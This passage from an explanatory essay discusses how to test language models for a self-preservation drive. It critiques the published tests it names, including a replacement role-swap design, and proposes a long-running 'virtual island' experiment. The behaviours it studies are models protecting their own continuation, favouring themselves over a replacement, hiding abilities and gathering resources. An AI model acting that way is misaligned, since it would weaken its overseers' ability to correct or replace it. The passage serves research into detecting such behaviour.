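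The changes work best together. If a model still protected its battery when the wording was neutral and it had nothing left to do, that behavior would be hard to explain without a drive to maintain itself.

Some published tests make the explanations harder to separate. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) offers a model two choices and asks for both its "superficial" thoughts and its "true inner thoughts", a wording that all but asks the model to supply a secret motive. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) has a better design. It gives one model the same decision twice, first as the system facing replacement and then as the candidate to replace it, and counts how often the model favours keeping the old system in the first role and installing the new one in the second. The performance figures are the same both times, so the merits of the two systems cannot explain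 a reversal, but the model might still be arguing for whichever side it was assigned.

Short tests can also miss a drive with subtle effects. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two prominent studies of self-preservation and finds that both tested only reactions to an acute threat. Neither tested whether models hide their abilities, gather resources or take precautions long before a threat appears, which are behaviors that long operation ought to affect.

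*Researchers Stranded an AI Agent on a Virtual Island* (Wright, 2026) describes an MIT study in which agents left to do as they chose invented games, built temples and drew mandalas. An experiment on long operation could adapt this setup. Researchers could run two such islands for months, with neutral wording and no assigned task, and let energy run out on only one of them. If the agents on that island kept adding to their reserves long after they had plenty, and gave up their games to do it, the behavior could not be explained by an assigned task or a story about death.
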